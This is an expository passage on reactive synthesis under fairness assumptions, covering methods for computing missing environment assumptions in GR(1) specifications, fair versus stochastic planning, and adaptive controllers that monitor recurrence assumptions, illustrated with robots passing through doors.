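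In the third case, the environment can itself make the assumption impossible to satisfy. If the door can jam permanently, for example, even the patient controller fails the test under GF open, although it does nothing to cause a jam. As in verification, the designer fixes this by replacing the assumption with GF(open ∨ jammed) and weakening the mission to match.

Ehlers and colleagues suggest a fallback for when no cooperative strategy exists at the start of a mission. The robot follows an ordinary winning strategy and switches to a cooperative strategy if the play reaches a position where one exists. Bloem and colleagues describe another compromise, the best-effort system of D'Ippolito and colleagues. Such a system may make an assumption fail after some history only if every other system that achieves the guarantees would also make the assumption unsatisfiable after that history.

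Both options produce a controller, but it may still stand in the doorway and hold the door shut. So if ordinary synthesis succeeds but non-conflicting synthesis fails, the designer should examine the assumptions before using a fallback.

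## How can a missing fairness assumption be found?

When synthesis fails, the environment can behave in a way that prevents the robot from satisfying its specification, and a program can search for an assumption that rules out that behavior. The search needs criteria, because many useless assumptions also make a mission realizable.

### Tests for a proposed assumption

Chatterjee et al. and Anand et al. both want an assumption that makes the mission realizable, that the environment can satisfy whatever the agent does, and that excludes as little behavior as possible. The table applies these three tests to the patrol mission. For the third, it uses the definition from Anand et al., who call an assumption permissive if it holds on every trace where the mission succeeds.

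| Assumption | Patrol is realizable | Environment can keep it | Permissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | yes | no | no |
| GF inB | yes | no | yes |
| F open | no | yes | yes |
| G open | yes | yes | no |
| GF open | yes | yes | yes |

If the assumption is False, any controller meets the specification, because no trace satisfies the assumption. If it is GF inB, the robot can make the assumption false by staying in H, and then it no longer has to patrol. G open excludes every successful patrol on which the door ever shuts, whereas GF open excludes no successful patrol, since each one needs the door to be open infinitely often.

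An assumption that includes the goal, such as the earlier one that the parcel eventually arrives, can pass all three tests, so the designer has to check for this separately.

It may seem simpler to ask for the weakest assumption that works, but Chatterjee and colleagues show that this can backfire. Consider, for delivery,

GF open ∨ F(inA ∧ X inH).

This is weaker than GF open, and it still makes delivery realizable because the patient controller never turns back from A to H. But the added clause restricts the robot rather than the door, since a robot that turns back even once must now reach B even if the door never opens again.

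There may also be no single weakest assumption. In the building with two doors, GF open1 and GF open2 are each enough for the robot. A weakest assumption would have to allow everything that either of them allows, so it would be at least as weak as GF open1 ∨ GF open2. That disjunction is already too weak, as shown earlier.

### Forbidding some moves and making others fair

Chatterjee and colleagues avoid these problems by restricting only the environment's moves on the game graph. Their algorithm has two steps.

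The algorithm first finds every state from which the mission could succeed if the two players cooperated. An environment move that leaves this set makes the mission impossible, so the assumption forbids such moves. With the ordinary door, the environment has no such moves. If the environment can also jam the door permanently, the assumption forbids jamming it before the robot has reached B.

Forbidding even fewer moves can have side effects. In one of their examples, forbidding either of two moves is enough to make the specification realizable, but forbidding only one leaves a single possible system, which keeps its output off forever, so the algorithm forbids both. They prove that it always finds the unique smallest set of forbidden moves that doesn't restrict the agent in this way.

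The second step chooses live edges from the moves that remain. The program starts by marking all of them as live and then removes the marks one at a time, restoring a mark only if the agent can't win without it. At the door, the environment has six moves, since it can open or shut the door with the robot in H, A or B. Only one has to stay live, which is opening the door when the robot is in A. The resulting assumption is

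GF inA → GF(inA ∧ X open),

the strong fairness assumption about the porter.

This set of live edges is locally minimal, meaning that the program can't remove any edge from it. A different set might be smaller, and finding the smallest is NP-hard. The proof again encodes 3-SAT. Each variable has two environment states, one for "true" and one for "false", and each state has a move to the goal. The environment can send the agent to any variable, where the agent picks one of its two states, or to any clause, where it picks the state of a literal in that clause. If the assumption may contain only one live edge per variable, it has to make exactly one of each variable's two states fair, which amounts to choosing a truth value. The agent can then win from every clause only if these choices satisfy the formula.

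To decide whether it can remove a mark, the program must solve a game with live edges, which Chatterjee and colleagues turn into a game of chance. At each state with live edges, a random draw either takes one of them or lets the environment choose among its other moves. As with Fairsyn's random disturbances, the agent wins under the fairness assumption from exactly the states where it can win the game of chance with probability one. In the door example, a robot waiting in A faces a coin toss at every step, so it gets through with probability one. For missions of the form GF p or FG p, each check takes quadratic time.

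They tried the method on a version of the circuit with the "cancel" signal. The computed assumption was weaker than GF ¬cancel, which they had found too demanding, but stronger than one they had written by hand. They found no LTL formula for it, so they could describe it only as an automaton, which is a drawback if an engineer has to judge whether it is reasonable.

### Assumptions that keep every way of cooperating

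Anand and colleagues look for permissive assumptions instead of minimal ones. An assumption is adequately permissive if it passes all three tests, the first of which requires that the agent win from every state where the two players could win together. For a parity game with n vertices, their algorithm finds such an assumption in O(n⁴) steps.

For a mission such as GF inB, the algorithm works outward from the goal. It collects the states from which the agent can reach the goal without help, and then the environment states with a move into that region. These moves form a live group. The algorithm then repeats the process from the larger region. With two doors, this gives

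GF(inA1 ∨ inA2) → GF((inA1 ∧ X open1) ∨ (inA2 ∧ X open2)).

The robot can wait at either door, and the assumption requires the door it chooses to open, so the designer doesn't have to decide which one will keep opening. For other missions, the algorithm may also forbid some moves or make them co-live, meaning they can happen only finitely many times.

Anand and colleagues compared their tool, SImPA, with a reimplementation of GIST, an earlier tool that uses only forbidden moves and live edges. On 230 parity games from the synthesis competition's benchmarks, SImPA was faster every time and always finished within the one-hour limit, taking 65 seconds on average. GIST ran out of time on 59 games and found no sufficient assumption for another 20. Some of those failures were unavoidable because live edges can't express a sufficient assumption for every parity game.

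They also tested an arbiter that shares a resource between two clients. SImPA found an assumption in 0.01 seconds, and GIST took 6.44 seconds. SImPA's assumption resembled the one researchers usually write by hand for this example but allowed the clients more freedom.

### Learning from the counterstrategy

Marked edges on a large graph are hard to read. Counterstrategy-guided refinement produces formulas instead, in a loop:

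1. Check whether the specification is realizable, and stop if it is.
2. Otherwise, compute a counterstrategy.
3. Propose assumptions that the counterstrategy violates.
4. Add each proposal to the specification separately and return to step 1.

Each failed proposal leads to further proposals, so the search forms a tree. In the delivery example, the counterstrategy is to shut the door at every step. A program can describe this behavior in several ways and negate each description to propose an assumption.

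| What the counterstrategy does | Assumption that excludes it | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| The door is shut at the first step | open | unrealizable |
| At some step the door is shut and stays shut at the next | G(open ∨ X open) | realizable |
| From some step on, the door is always shut | GF open | realizable |

The first candidate fails for the same reason as F open, so it would need another round. The other two candidates both work, but GF open is the weaker assumption.

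The main difficulty is choosing which variables the candidates should contain. Earlier methods required the user to supply either templates for the formulas or a list of variables. *Interpolation-Based GR(1) Assumptions Refinement* (Cavezza and Alrajeh, 2016) chooses the variables automatically using Craig interpolation. If two statements contradict each other, an interpolant is a third statement that follows from the first, contradicts the second, and uses only variables that both contain. Here the first statement describes a run of the counterstrategy together with the existing assumptions, and the second contains the guarantees that the run violates. The interpolant therefore isolates what the environment did to cause the violation, and negating it gives the candidates.

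In the lift specification described earlier, the lift can't move if nobody presses a button. The first interpolant led to the assumption that someone is pressing a button at the start, which contradicts an existing assumption that nobody is. Cavezza and Alrajeh then wrote out the first pass through the counterstrategy's loop as separate steps and interpolated again. This gave two usable candidates: that at least one button is pressed infinitely often, and that at least one button is pressed in every two consecutive steps.

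The loop discards candidates that contradict the existing assumptions, but it doesn't test whether the agent can break them. A designer should still run the well-separation test on the result.

Cavezza and Alrajeh compared interpolation with choosing variables at random, running each method for up to 24 hours on three bus arbiters and three robot specifications. On the bus arbiters and a robot that sorts Lego pieces by color, more than 15% of the candidates from interpolation made the specification realizable, while almost none of the random ones did. Random choice found no solution for the color sorter or the largest arbiter. On the two smaller robot specifications, interpolation finished within 10 seconds and found two solutions for the first and three for the second. Random choice ran all day and found 873 and 43, so it can still be useful when there are few variables to choose from.

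### Removing assumptions that later ones replace

Because the loop only ever adds assumptions, it can keep some that it no longer needs. Cavezza, Alrajeh and György (2019), in *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications*, give the example of a controller that must repeatedly grant access to valid data, but can't mark the data as valid while a "clear" signal is on. The loop first proposes GF ¬clear. This isn't enough, because the environment can turn the signal off only when the controller isn't ready to use the opportunity. The loop then adds

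G(¬valid → X ¬clear),

which says that the signal is off whenever the data was not valid one step earlier. This assumption is enough by itself, so GF ¬clear only restricts the environment further.

Their algorithm records which counterstrategies each assumption excludes and drops an assumption if the others already exclude the same ones. For the color sorter, the ordinary search returned solutions of three to six assumptions, while every solution from the new search had only one.

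The new search can also miss solutions. For the largest bus arbiter, it found none in 24 hours, while the ordinary search found ten, each with four assumptions. A hybrid that explored both kinds of candidate found three solutions, and one of them made some of the assumptions in all ten earlier solutions unnecessary.

Computing counterstrategies can be slow. Kuvent, Maoz and Ringert (2017), in *A Symbolic Justice Violations Transition System for Unrealizable GR(1) Specifications*, introduced an alternative representation and tested it on benchmarks that included 14 unrealizable specifications for Lego robots. It was usually much smaller than the counterstrategy and was orders of magnitude faster to compute. Maoz, Ringert and Shalom (2019), in *Symbolic Repairs for GR(1) Specifications*, used this representation in an algorithm that can suggest many different repairs but may fail to find one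 even when one exists. They also gave an algorithm that works directly from the specification and always finds a repair if one exists, but suggests only one.

### Measuring weakness

A search may return dozens of solutions, and designers usually prefer the weakest. If one assumption implies another, the implied one is at least as weak, but often neither implies the other. Cavezza, Alrajeh and György give an example in *A Weakness Measure for GR(1) Formulae*, in which three devices share a bus. One assumption is that device 1 requests access infinitely often, GF r₁. Another is that devices 2 and 3 request it together infinitely often, GF(r₂ ∧ r₃). The second seems more demanding, but neither implies the other.

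Entropy, the rate at which the number of allowed finite beginnings grows with their length, doesn't work as a measure of how strong a fairness assumption is. Any finite sequence of door settings can continue in a way that satisfies GF open, so GF open has the same entropy as no assumption at all. FG open has that entropy too, although it is much stronger than GF open.

They use Hausdorff dimension instead, which measures how much freedom remains in the long run. For a single door, FG open has dimension 0 because eventually only one setting is possible at each step. GF open has dimension 1, but so does having no assumption. They therefore add a second number, the dimension of the set of traces that the fairness condition excludes.

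In the bus example, there are eight combinations of requests at each step. A trace that violates GF r₁ eventually uses only the four in which device 1 makes no request, so the excluded set has dimension log 4 / log 8, or about 0.67. A trace that violates GF(r₂ ∧ r₃) eventually uses only six of the eight, which gives log 6 / log 8, or about 0.86. By this measure, GF(r₂ ∧ r₃) excludes more and is the stronger assumption, as intuition suggests. However, the measure ignores how likely each trace is, so it rates GF r₁ as the weaker assumption even if device 1 is broken and GF r₁ is false.

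### Language models as authors of assumptions

All these programs treat "open" as just a variable. A language model can also use the variable's name and a description of the building, and may suggest that an office door will open again because office doors usually do.

Recent work applies language models to closely related tasks. *INPROVF* (2025) uses them to repair robot controllers after an assumption fails. In *Natural Synthesis* (2026), large reasoning models write the implementation in a hardware description language, with feedback from a model checker. The models outperformed dedicated synthesis tools in an evaluation based on 1,586 specifications from the 2025 synthesis competition.

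That experiment measures how well models satisfy a given specification, which is a different skill from choosing its assumptions. The researchers also removed all names and comments from the specifications so that the models would get no hints. Someone writing assumptions would need those names and comments, because they connect the formulas to real doors and people.

A model checker can reject a wrong implementation, but no comparable program can reject a false assumption about a building. Synthesis tools can check that an assumption proposed by a model makes the mission realizable and that the environment can satisfy the assumption. As the parcel example shows, they also need to check that the assumption doesn't include the goal, since a model that only has to make the specification realizable could assume success.

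### A sufficient assumption may be false

These methods find what the robot needs from the door, but someone still has to check whether the door behaves that way. If the specification is the same, the program returns GF open for both a busy door and a bricked-up one.

Experiments with bus arbiters show that an assumption that makes a specification realizable can be much stronger than the original one. Cavezza and Alrajeh had made the arbiter specifications unrealizable by deleting the assumption that the bus is ready infinitely often (GF ready). For the arbiter with four devices, one of the solutions that Cavezza and colleagues later found was G(¬ready → X ready), which makes the specification realizable but allows the bus to be unready for only one step at a time. A slower bus could violate this assumption and still satisfy the original one.

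Even a permissive assumption can be false for a door that always reopens. The impatient controller passes verification under the live edge that Chatterjee and colleagues' method finds, but it would never get through a swinging door that is shut every time the controller tries it.

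## When is it true that a disturbance will relent, and what can be done if it does not?

Watching the door can't confirm GF open, so a designer who assumes it needs another reason to think the door won't stay shut forever. The usual reasons are that the door opens by chance, that physics forces it open, or that whoever is blocking it needs to go elsewhere.

### A door that opens by chance

Suppose the door is open with probability 0.1 at each step, independently. The chance that it stays shut for 50 steps while a robot waits in A is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. For n steps the chance is 0.9ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, so the chance that the door stays shut forever is zero. The same calculation applies after each opening, so GF open holds with probability one.

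It isn't enough for the door to have some chance of opening at every step. Suppose the hinges are rusting, and the chance of an opening at step n is only 1/n², starting from n = 2. The chance that the door stays shut from step 2 to step N is

(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9) ⋯ (1 − 1/N²) = (N + 1)/(2N),

because each factor equals (n − 1)(n + 1)/n² and nearly everything cancels. As N grows, this approaches one half, so the door stays shut forever with probability one half.

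The Borel–Cantelli lemmas, two standard results in probability theory, give a general test based on the sum of the door's chances of opening at each step. If the sum is finite, the door opens only finitely often with probability one. If the sum is infinite and the steps are independent, it opens infinitely often with probability one.

| Chance of an opening at step n | Chance that the door never opens | Chance that GF open is true |
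|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/n | 0 | 1 |
| 1/n² | 1/2 | 0 |

Independence between attempts is often the weakest assumption. Suppose one door in a hundred is bricked up, and each of the others opens independently with probability 0.1 at each step. For a door chosen at random, GF open (the door is open infinitely often) has probability 0.99. Waiting longer doesn't help at a bricked-up door, because every attempt fails for the same reason. If the robot finds its door shut for 50 steps in a row, the probability that the door is bricked up rises from 1% to about 66%. After 100 steps, it is over 99%.

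A robot can sometimes complete its mission even if a fairness assumption is false. If the door jams permanently with probability 0.001 at each step, and otherwise opens with probability 0.1, it will eventually jam, so GF open is false with probability one. But a robot waiting in A gets through before the jam about 99% of the time, so it will probably complete a delivery, although it can't patrol forever.

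### Strong cyclic plans

Random choice is a stronger assumption than fair choice because, as Banerjee and colleagues point out, a fair environment can still choose the order of the outcomes.

Researchers in automated planning have studied this difference, usually in a setting where the agent always knows the current state but an action can have several possible outcomes. A strong plan reaches the goal within a bounded number of steps, whatever the outcomes. A strong cyclic plan may loop, as long as the goal remains reachable from every state the plan can lead to. "Go to the door, wait, cross" is strong cyclic but not strong, because the wait has no bound.

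A strong cyclic plan succeeds if the outcomes are fair, but "fair" can mean two things. Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2019), in *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains*, define them as follows:

- **Stochastic fairness:** each possible outcome has some nonzero probability, which the planner may not know.
- **State-action fairness:** if the agent takes an action a in a state s infinitely often, each possible next state s′ follows infinitely often, or GF(s ∧ a) → GF(s ∧ a ∧ X s′).

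The second kind of fairness has the same form as a live edge. The two kinds are interchangeable for a mission that only has to reach a goal. Under either one, the play eventually settles in a group of states that it can't leave and keeps visiting all of them. If a strong cyclic plan never reached the goal, the goal would be unreachable from some state in that group, which the definition of a strong cyclic plan rules out.

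For other missions they can differ. In an example from Aminof and colleagues, there are three places in a row: left, middle and right. From either end the agent always moves to the middle, and from the middle it moves to one end or the other. The goal is to be on the left at some step and on the left again two steps later. The trace

left, middle, right, middle, left, middle, right, middle, …

is state-action fair, because both moves from the middle occur infinitely often, but it never meets the goal. If the moves are random, the agent has a new chance to succeed every time it leaves the left end, so it succeeds with probability one.

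This difference led to errors in three published papers identified by Aminof and colleagues. The papers' algorithms combine the planning problem with an automaton that tracks progress toward the goal. This can split the middle state into two copies, depending on where the agent came from. The algorithms then assume fairness in each copy separately, which is a stronger assumption than fairness in the original state. Marking both copies of "open the door" as live in the two-step crossing was the same mistake. The algorithms are correct for stochastic fairness. For state-action fairness, Aminof and colleagues give a different algorithm that turns the problem into a Rabin game.

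### Mixing fair and adversarial outcomes

A robot may face both fair outcomes, such as a gripper slipping at random, and unfair ones, such as a rival robot taking whichever part is needed most. Some planners therefore let the user label each action as fair or adversarial. *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues, 2021) makes fairness conditional. Its assumption A/B means that the actions in A are fair on any trace where the actions in B occur only finitely often.

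Conditional fairness is useful when a planner doesn't track a count. Suppose a robot is removing blocks from a pile, and the planner records only whether the pile is empty. Each removal then has two possible outcomes, "empty" and "not yet empty". Removing blocks is fair, meaning that repeated removals eventually empty the pile, provided the robot adds blocks only finitely often. The assumption doesn't depend on chance, because a finite pile can't shrink forever.

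Rodriguez and colleagues use a problem with four states to show how much the conditions matter. Action a leads from the start to one of two middle states, and action b leads from either of them to the goal or back to the start. The only possible plan is to alternate a and b. It works if b is fair, even if a is adversarial, because only b can reach the goal. It fails if a is fair and b is adversarial. It also fails if b is fair only on traces where a eventually stops, because a plan that keeps returning to the start uses a infinitely often.

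### Physics and other agents

Physical grounds for assuming fairness usually depend on how well the machine is built. Schmuck and colleagues suggest live edges for landings and grasps, which will eventually succeed only if the low-level flight controller is correct and the robot is programmed well. They also assume that strong gusts occur only sporadically, which depends on the weather. Physics often sets a deadline as well, which a live edge leaves out. For example, an aircraft 300 meters up that descends at 1 meter per second or more lands within 300 seconds.

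When the disturbance is another agent, we can expect it to relent because of its own goal. Banerjee and colleagues give the example of a robot waiting at a narrow passage, which can assume that the passage will always eventually clear if all the other robots have distant goals to reach. Similarly, one program can assume that another will leave a critical section if the other's code ensures that it does.

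This reasoning can become circular. Suppose two robots meet in the passage, each with a controller that assumes the other will move out of the way. If both wait, both assumptions are false, so each robot satisfies its specification but neither gets through. To avoid this, at least one robot has to make way without assuming that the other will. People can also have goals that keep them where they are, and if someone wants to keep the robot out, there are no grounds for assuming fairness.

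### What the robot can notice

A robot can detect when a safety assumption such as "the door is open at least once in every ten steps" fails, and can then take another route or call for help. It can never detect that GF open ("the door is open infinitely often") has failed, because however long the door has stayed closed, it could still open later.

As a result, the robot needs different responses to the two kinds of failure. Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues (2010), in *Robustness in the Presence of Liveness*, conclude that a system must keep trying to meet its guarantees without knowing whether the environment is meeting the assumptions. The system also can't relax a safety rule when a fairness assumption is broken, because it never learns that the assumption is broken.

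### Keeping as many guarantees as possible

In ordinary synthesis, one broken assumption releases the robot from all its recurrence guarantees. If the robot patrols ten rooms behind ten doors, and one door stays shut forever, the specification doesn't require it to visit the other nine.

Bloem and colleagues study this with a version of the dining philosophers problem. Five philosophers sit around a table with one chopstick between each pair of neighbors. Each needs two chopsticks to eat, so neighbors can't eat at the same time. A scheduler decides who eats and must eventually feed everyone who is hungry, on the assumption that anyone who is eating will eventually be full.

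If philosopher 1 is hungry forever, one scheduler synthesized with an ordinary tool lets philosophers 1 and 3 eat forever and starves the other three. A better scheduler would let 3 and 4 take turns, so that only the neighbors of philosopher 1 would starve.

The better scheduler comes from adding requirements of the form "if at least k assumptions hold, at least l guarantees hold". The designer ranks the possible requirements, and the synthesis algorithm finds the highest-ranked one that is realizable. The scheduler doesn't need to identify which philosopher is misbehaving, because its strategy works whoever it is. However, "at least k of m assumptions" stands for a long list of combinations, and translating it into a form the algorithm can use makes it exponentially longer.

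### Recovering from a broken safety assumption

If the robot can see that an assumption has failed, it can change its specification while it is running. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (Meng and Kress-Gazit, 2024) describes a robot that must go from an assembly area to a loading area without entering a region that contains an obstacle. The robot can go through an aisle, and its specification assumes that the obstacle stays in a walkway on the other side. Before the robot sets off, the obstacle moves into the aisle.

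A monitor compares each step with the safety assumptions and detects the change. The software then weakens the violated assumption to allow the move it just observed. This makes the mission unrealizable, so a repair program looks for a new skill that would make it realizable again and finds a route through the walkway.

An earlier method by Wong and colleagues would have prompted the user for a recurrence assumption that the obstacle is out of the aisle infinitely often, and the robot would have waited. Waiting works if the obstacle is a person walking past, but not if it is a pallet left there. The new route doesn't depend on the obstacle moving again. But if the repair program finds no suitable skill, the method fails, and waiting may be the only option left.

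Searching for new skills becomes too slow in large state spaces, so *INPROVF* uses a language model to propose them. The software gives the model a description of the workspace, the controller and the violation in ordinary language. It then checks whether the specification is realizable with the proposed skill and, if it isn't, prompts the model again with an explanation of the problem. The researchers tested the method on 12 violations.

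In one example, a robot is carrying a full cup from one table to another when the cup unexpectedly becomes empty. The robot may not enter a certain region with an empty cup, so the new skill takes it back the way it came. The robot then puts the cup on the loading table and waits for someone to fill it. The repair deals with a broken safety assumption, but the mission still depends on a recurrence assumption that someone will eventually fill the cup.

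### Weakening "always" to "always eventually"

A broken safety assumption can also be replaced with a fairness assumption. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) discusses an arbiter that shares a bus between two devices. The arbiter must eventually grant every request, but it must not grant anything while inactive. The original specification assumes G active, meaning that the arbiter is always active, but someone then observes it inactive.

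An earlier repair method dropped both the assumption and the rule against granting while inactive, so the new controller's behavior no longer depended on whether the arbiter was active. Georgescu and colleagues suggest assuming GF active instead, because an arbiter that is inactive now may become active later. This makes the specification realizable with all its original guarantees. They report that in their case studies, their learning algorithm also found repairs that kept every guarantee.

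They mention another repair that keeps every guarantee, which is to assume

G((grant1 ∨ grant2) → active).

This assumption is logically equivalent to the guarantee that the arbiter never grants anything while inactive, so the controller can make the assumption false. If the arbiter stays inactive forever, the controller can satisfy the specification by granting a request anyway, which the guarantee was supposed to prevent. The controller can't make GF active false, because only the environment controls whether the arbiter is active, but the designer still needs a reason to believe that GF active holds.

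### An environment that isn't an adversary

In *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games*, Krishna, Mallik and Suman (2026) propose a controller that estimates which recurrence assumptions are true and adjusts its behavior to match. Their example is a robot vacuum that has to keep visiting every room in an apartment, on the assumption that every door opens infinitely often. If some doors stay shut, the vacuum should keep visiting the rooms it can still reach.

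Because the robot can't learn anything useful from an adversary's past behavior, Krishna and colleagues assume that the environment meets two conditions, as long as the robot always leaves it a way to satisfy all its assumptions, as a non-conflicting strategy does:

- The same set of doors opens infinitely often, whatever the robot does.
- For each strategy of the robot, there is a limit on how long each of those doors stays shut between openings.

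The robot knows neither the set of doors nor the limits.

A swinging door meets both conditions. The porter who opens the door only for a waiting robot doesn't meet the first, because whether the door keeps opening depends on where the robot goes. A door that opens at random doesn't meet the second, because for any given limit, it will with probability one eventually stay shut for longer. The definition therefore excludes many of the doors that give the best grounds for assuming fairness.

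### A library of strategies

Before the robot starts, the software computes one strategy for each set of assumptions that might hold. With three doors, there are eight sets. Each strategy achieves as many guarantees as possible when only the assumptions in its set hold. It must also leave the environment able to satisfy all the assumptions, and it must never enter a state from which the robot can no longer complete the original mission.

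The program tries the largest sets of guarantees first and, for each of these, the smallest sets of assumptions. A strategy that works when only door 1 keeps opening also works when doors 1 and 2 do, so the program saves it for both cases unless it has already found a better one. Its running time is exponential in the number of assumptions and guarantees. Combining the robust synthesis of Bloem and colleagues with non-conflicting strategies would take doubly exponential time.

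### Monitoring a recurrence assumption

While the robot is running, a monitor for each door keeps a score w between 0 and 1 and a decay rate α. When the door is open, the monitor sets w to 1 and multiplies α by a constant λ < 1. When the door is shut, it multiplies w by 1 − α. The score therefore falls while the door is shut, but more slowly the more often the door has opened.

If the door eventually stays shut, α stops changing and w shrinks to 0. If the door keeps opening and the waits between openings have an upper limit, α becomes so small that w hardly falls between openings, so w approaches 1. This is consistent with the fact that no finite observation can settle whether GF open is true, because the score is always provisional.

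In their experiments, α starts at 0.5 and λ is 0.9. The table shows what these values imply.

| Openings so far | Score after 10 shut steps | Shut steps before the score falls below one half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 2 |
| 20 | 0.53 | 12 |
| 50 | 0.97 | 269 |
| 100 | over 0.999 | about 52,000 |

The monitor is therefore very slow to react when a door that has opened many times stops opening. It would react sooner if the door had opened fewer times or if λ were closer to 1, but a λ closer to 1 would also make it treat a slow but reliable door as suspect for longer.

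### Choosing a strategy at random

The controller combines the scores into a weight for each set of doors. For a nonempty set B at step t, it computes

s = (lowest score in B) − max(highest score outside B, γ), where γ = 1/ln(3 + t),

and gives B the weight (1 + s)/(1 − s). A separate monitor, which tracks whether any door is open, provides the weight for the empty set. At each of its turns, the robot picks a strategy from the library at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.

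For example, suppose that at step 1,000 with two doors, door 1 has a score of 0.95, door 2 has 0.1, and the monitor for "any door" has 0.95. The robot uses the strategy for "only door 1" about 90% of the time, the strategy for "both doors" about 9% of the time, and the other two about 1% of the time.

A simpler controller could do without monitors by trying each strategy in turn for longer and longer periods. Eventually each period would be longer than the longest wait, so the right strategy would succeed infinitely often. But the robot would also spend longer and longer on the wrong strategies.

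### Convergence

Krishna and colleagues prove that, if the environment meets their two conditions, the probability of choosing the right strategy approaches one. The proof is difficult because the robot's choices affect what it observes, and its observations affect its choices. The term γ shrinks slowly enough that no strategy becomes too unlikely too soon. The chance that the robot follows a given strategy for N steps in a row, in a block of 2N steps around time t, is at least a constant times 1/(ln t)ᴺ. These chances add up to infinity, so by a version of the Borel–Cantelli test, such runs occur infinitely often. The proof would fail if the chances shrank like 1/n², as in the rusting door example, because their sum would then be finite.

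The guarantee covers only the part of the game where the robot ends up. At the start, the robot may follow the wrong strategy through a one-way door into a wing with fewer rooms. It will then do as well as it can in that wing.

They tested their tool, Grace, against their own implementation of the doubly exponential method on 12 small problems, with game graphs of 12 to 54 vertices and two or three assumptions each. Grace was faster on eight of the problems. On the hardest, a scheduler with three assumptions and three guarantees, Grace took 46 minutes, while the other method timed out after an hour. Grace was slower on several of the smallest problems, including an arbiter that took it 3.9 seconds and the other method 1.8.

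In simulations, the probability of choosing the right strategy took an average of 72 to 274 steps, depending on the problem, to rise above 99% and stay there. The published formula can't produce these figures. At step 300, γ is about 0.175, so the weight of the right set is at most about 10.4. With two or more assumptions, at least one other set always has a weight of about 0.7 or more, which limits the probability to about 94%. The tool presumably uses a smaller γ. With the published γ, the probability would still approach one, but would take more than 10²⁰ steps to reach 99%.
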